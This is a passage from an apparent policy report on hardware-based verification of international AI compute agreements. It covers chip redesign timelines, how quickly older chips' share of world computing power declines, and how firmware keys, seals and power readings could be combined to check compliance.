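An agency could also concentrate on new chips, designed from the start for several states to control together. Petrie and Aarne expect this option to give the best security, because the guarantee processor could be on the same piece of silicon as the GPU. But it requires the vendor's help and doesn't cover chips already sold. They estimate that adding the mechanism to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total.

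Today's chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power as companies install more. If the total grows by a factor of g each year and owners retire none of today's chips, those chips will make up g^−t of it after t years. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Its earlier estimate for the period since 2022 was 3.3-fold a year. The rate could fall further, especially if an agreement on AI reduced demand for chips.

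| Growth per year | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 2.6-fold | 38% | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% |

Retirements would lower these shares, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* suggests they have little effect on total computing power, because most of it comes from recent shipments. Computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees possible signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

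The table counts from today, but vendors will keep selling chips of the old design while they develop the new one. If development takes two years and growth stays at 2.6-fold a year, there will be 6.8 times as much old-design computing power as there is now. Old-design chips' share of computing power will begin to fall only after the new chips start shipping, reaching 15% two years later and 6% after three. If development takes one to four years, as Petrie and Aarne estimate, old designs would still provide 6% of the world's computing power four to seven years from now. Ansari warns that chip-making may also spread to more companies during this period, which would make it harder to require a common design.

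An agency could shorten the wait by having vendors write its key into a spare fused slot on the chips they already make, where the design has one. Each year that vendors delayed this would add to the number of chips outside the arrangement.

A small share can still be a lot of computing power. At a third of their peak speed, the cloud company's 10,000 H100s could do 10^25 operations in about two and a half weeks, and could still do so in 2030 if they worked. Old chips will therefore matter for as long as they run if a treaty sets a fixed limit on the size of training runs. If the treaty is instead meant to keep rivals from getting ahead of one another, the chips' share of total computing power is a better guide to how much they matter. That share will fall even faster for running AI agents, since capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, Epoch AI estimates. At that rate, today's chips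 would provide only about 5% of it after two years.

These are world averages, and a country that cannot import the newest chips will depend on old ones for longer. Petrie and Aarne think adding devices to existing chips could be especially important in such a country.

### When moving the keys is still worth the effort

On the same assumptions, old-design chips will provide most of the world's computing power for roughly the next two to five years. During that time, the software-only parts of a handover could be a useful stopgap. An agency could set up its own verifier and certify identity keys without changing the chips. A countersignature rule would need a firmware update, which engineers could probably write in months, while the network card and enclosure would take years.

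The chips' reports would also be more convincing alongside other evidence. An operator who used a copied identity key to hide a training run would still have to explain the electricity it used. If reports, power readings and traffic checks each missed a violation half the time, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. Their failures would be less independent if the same technicians could tamper with all the equipment, so the agency should have different people install and maintain each system. Petrie and Aarne expect that attested software would probably fail against a skilled state with unrestricted access to the chips. They think it could still be useful until better hardware arrives if seals, sensors and intelligence agencies provided additional checks.

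The case for moving keys is weaker if inspectors must visit every chip. While they had each server open, they could seal it or replace its network card, which would give them evidence that does not depend on the vendor. But if they were already installing seals, certifying the chips' identity keys would add little work.

The best option also depends on which keys the chip accepts. If its fuses hold only the vendor's key, the vendor could cancel a rule requiring countersignatures with another update. In the maker state, an agency would therefore get more from seals and traffic limits than from new firmware. If the chip has a reserve key or supports owner keys that the vendor cannot override, a handover is worth doing even at a sealed site, because the operator of a sealed server can still install hostile firmware over the network.
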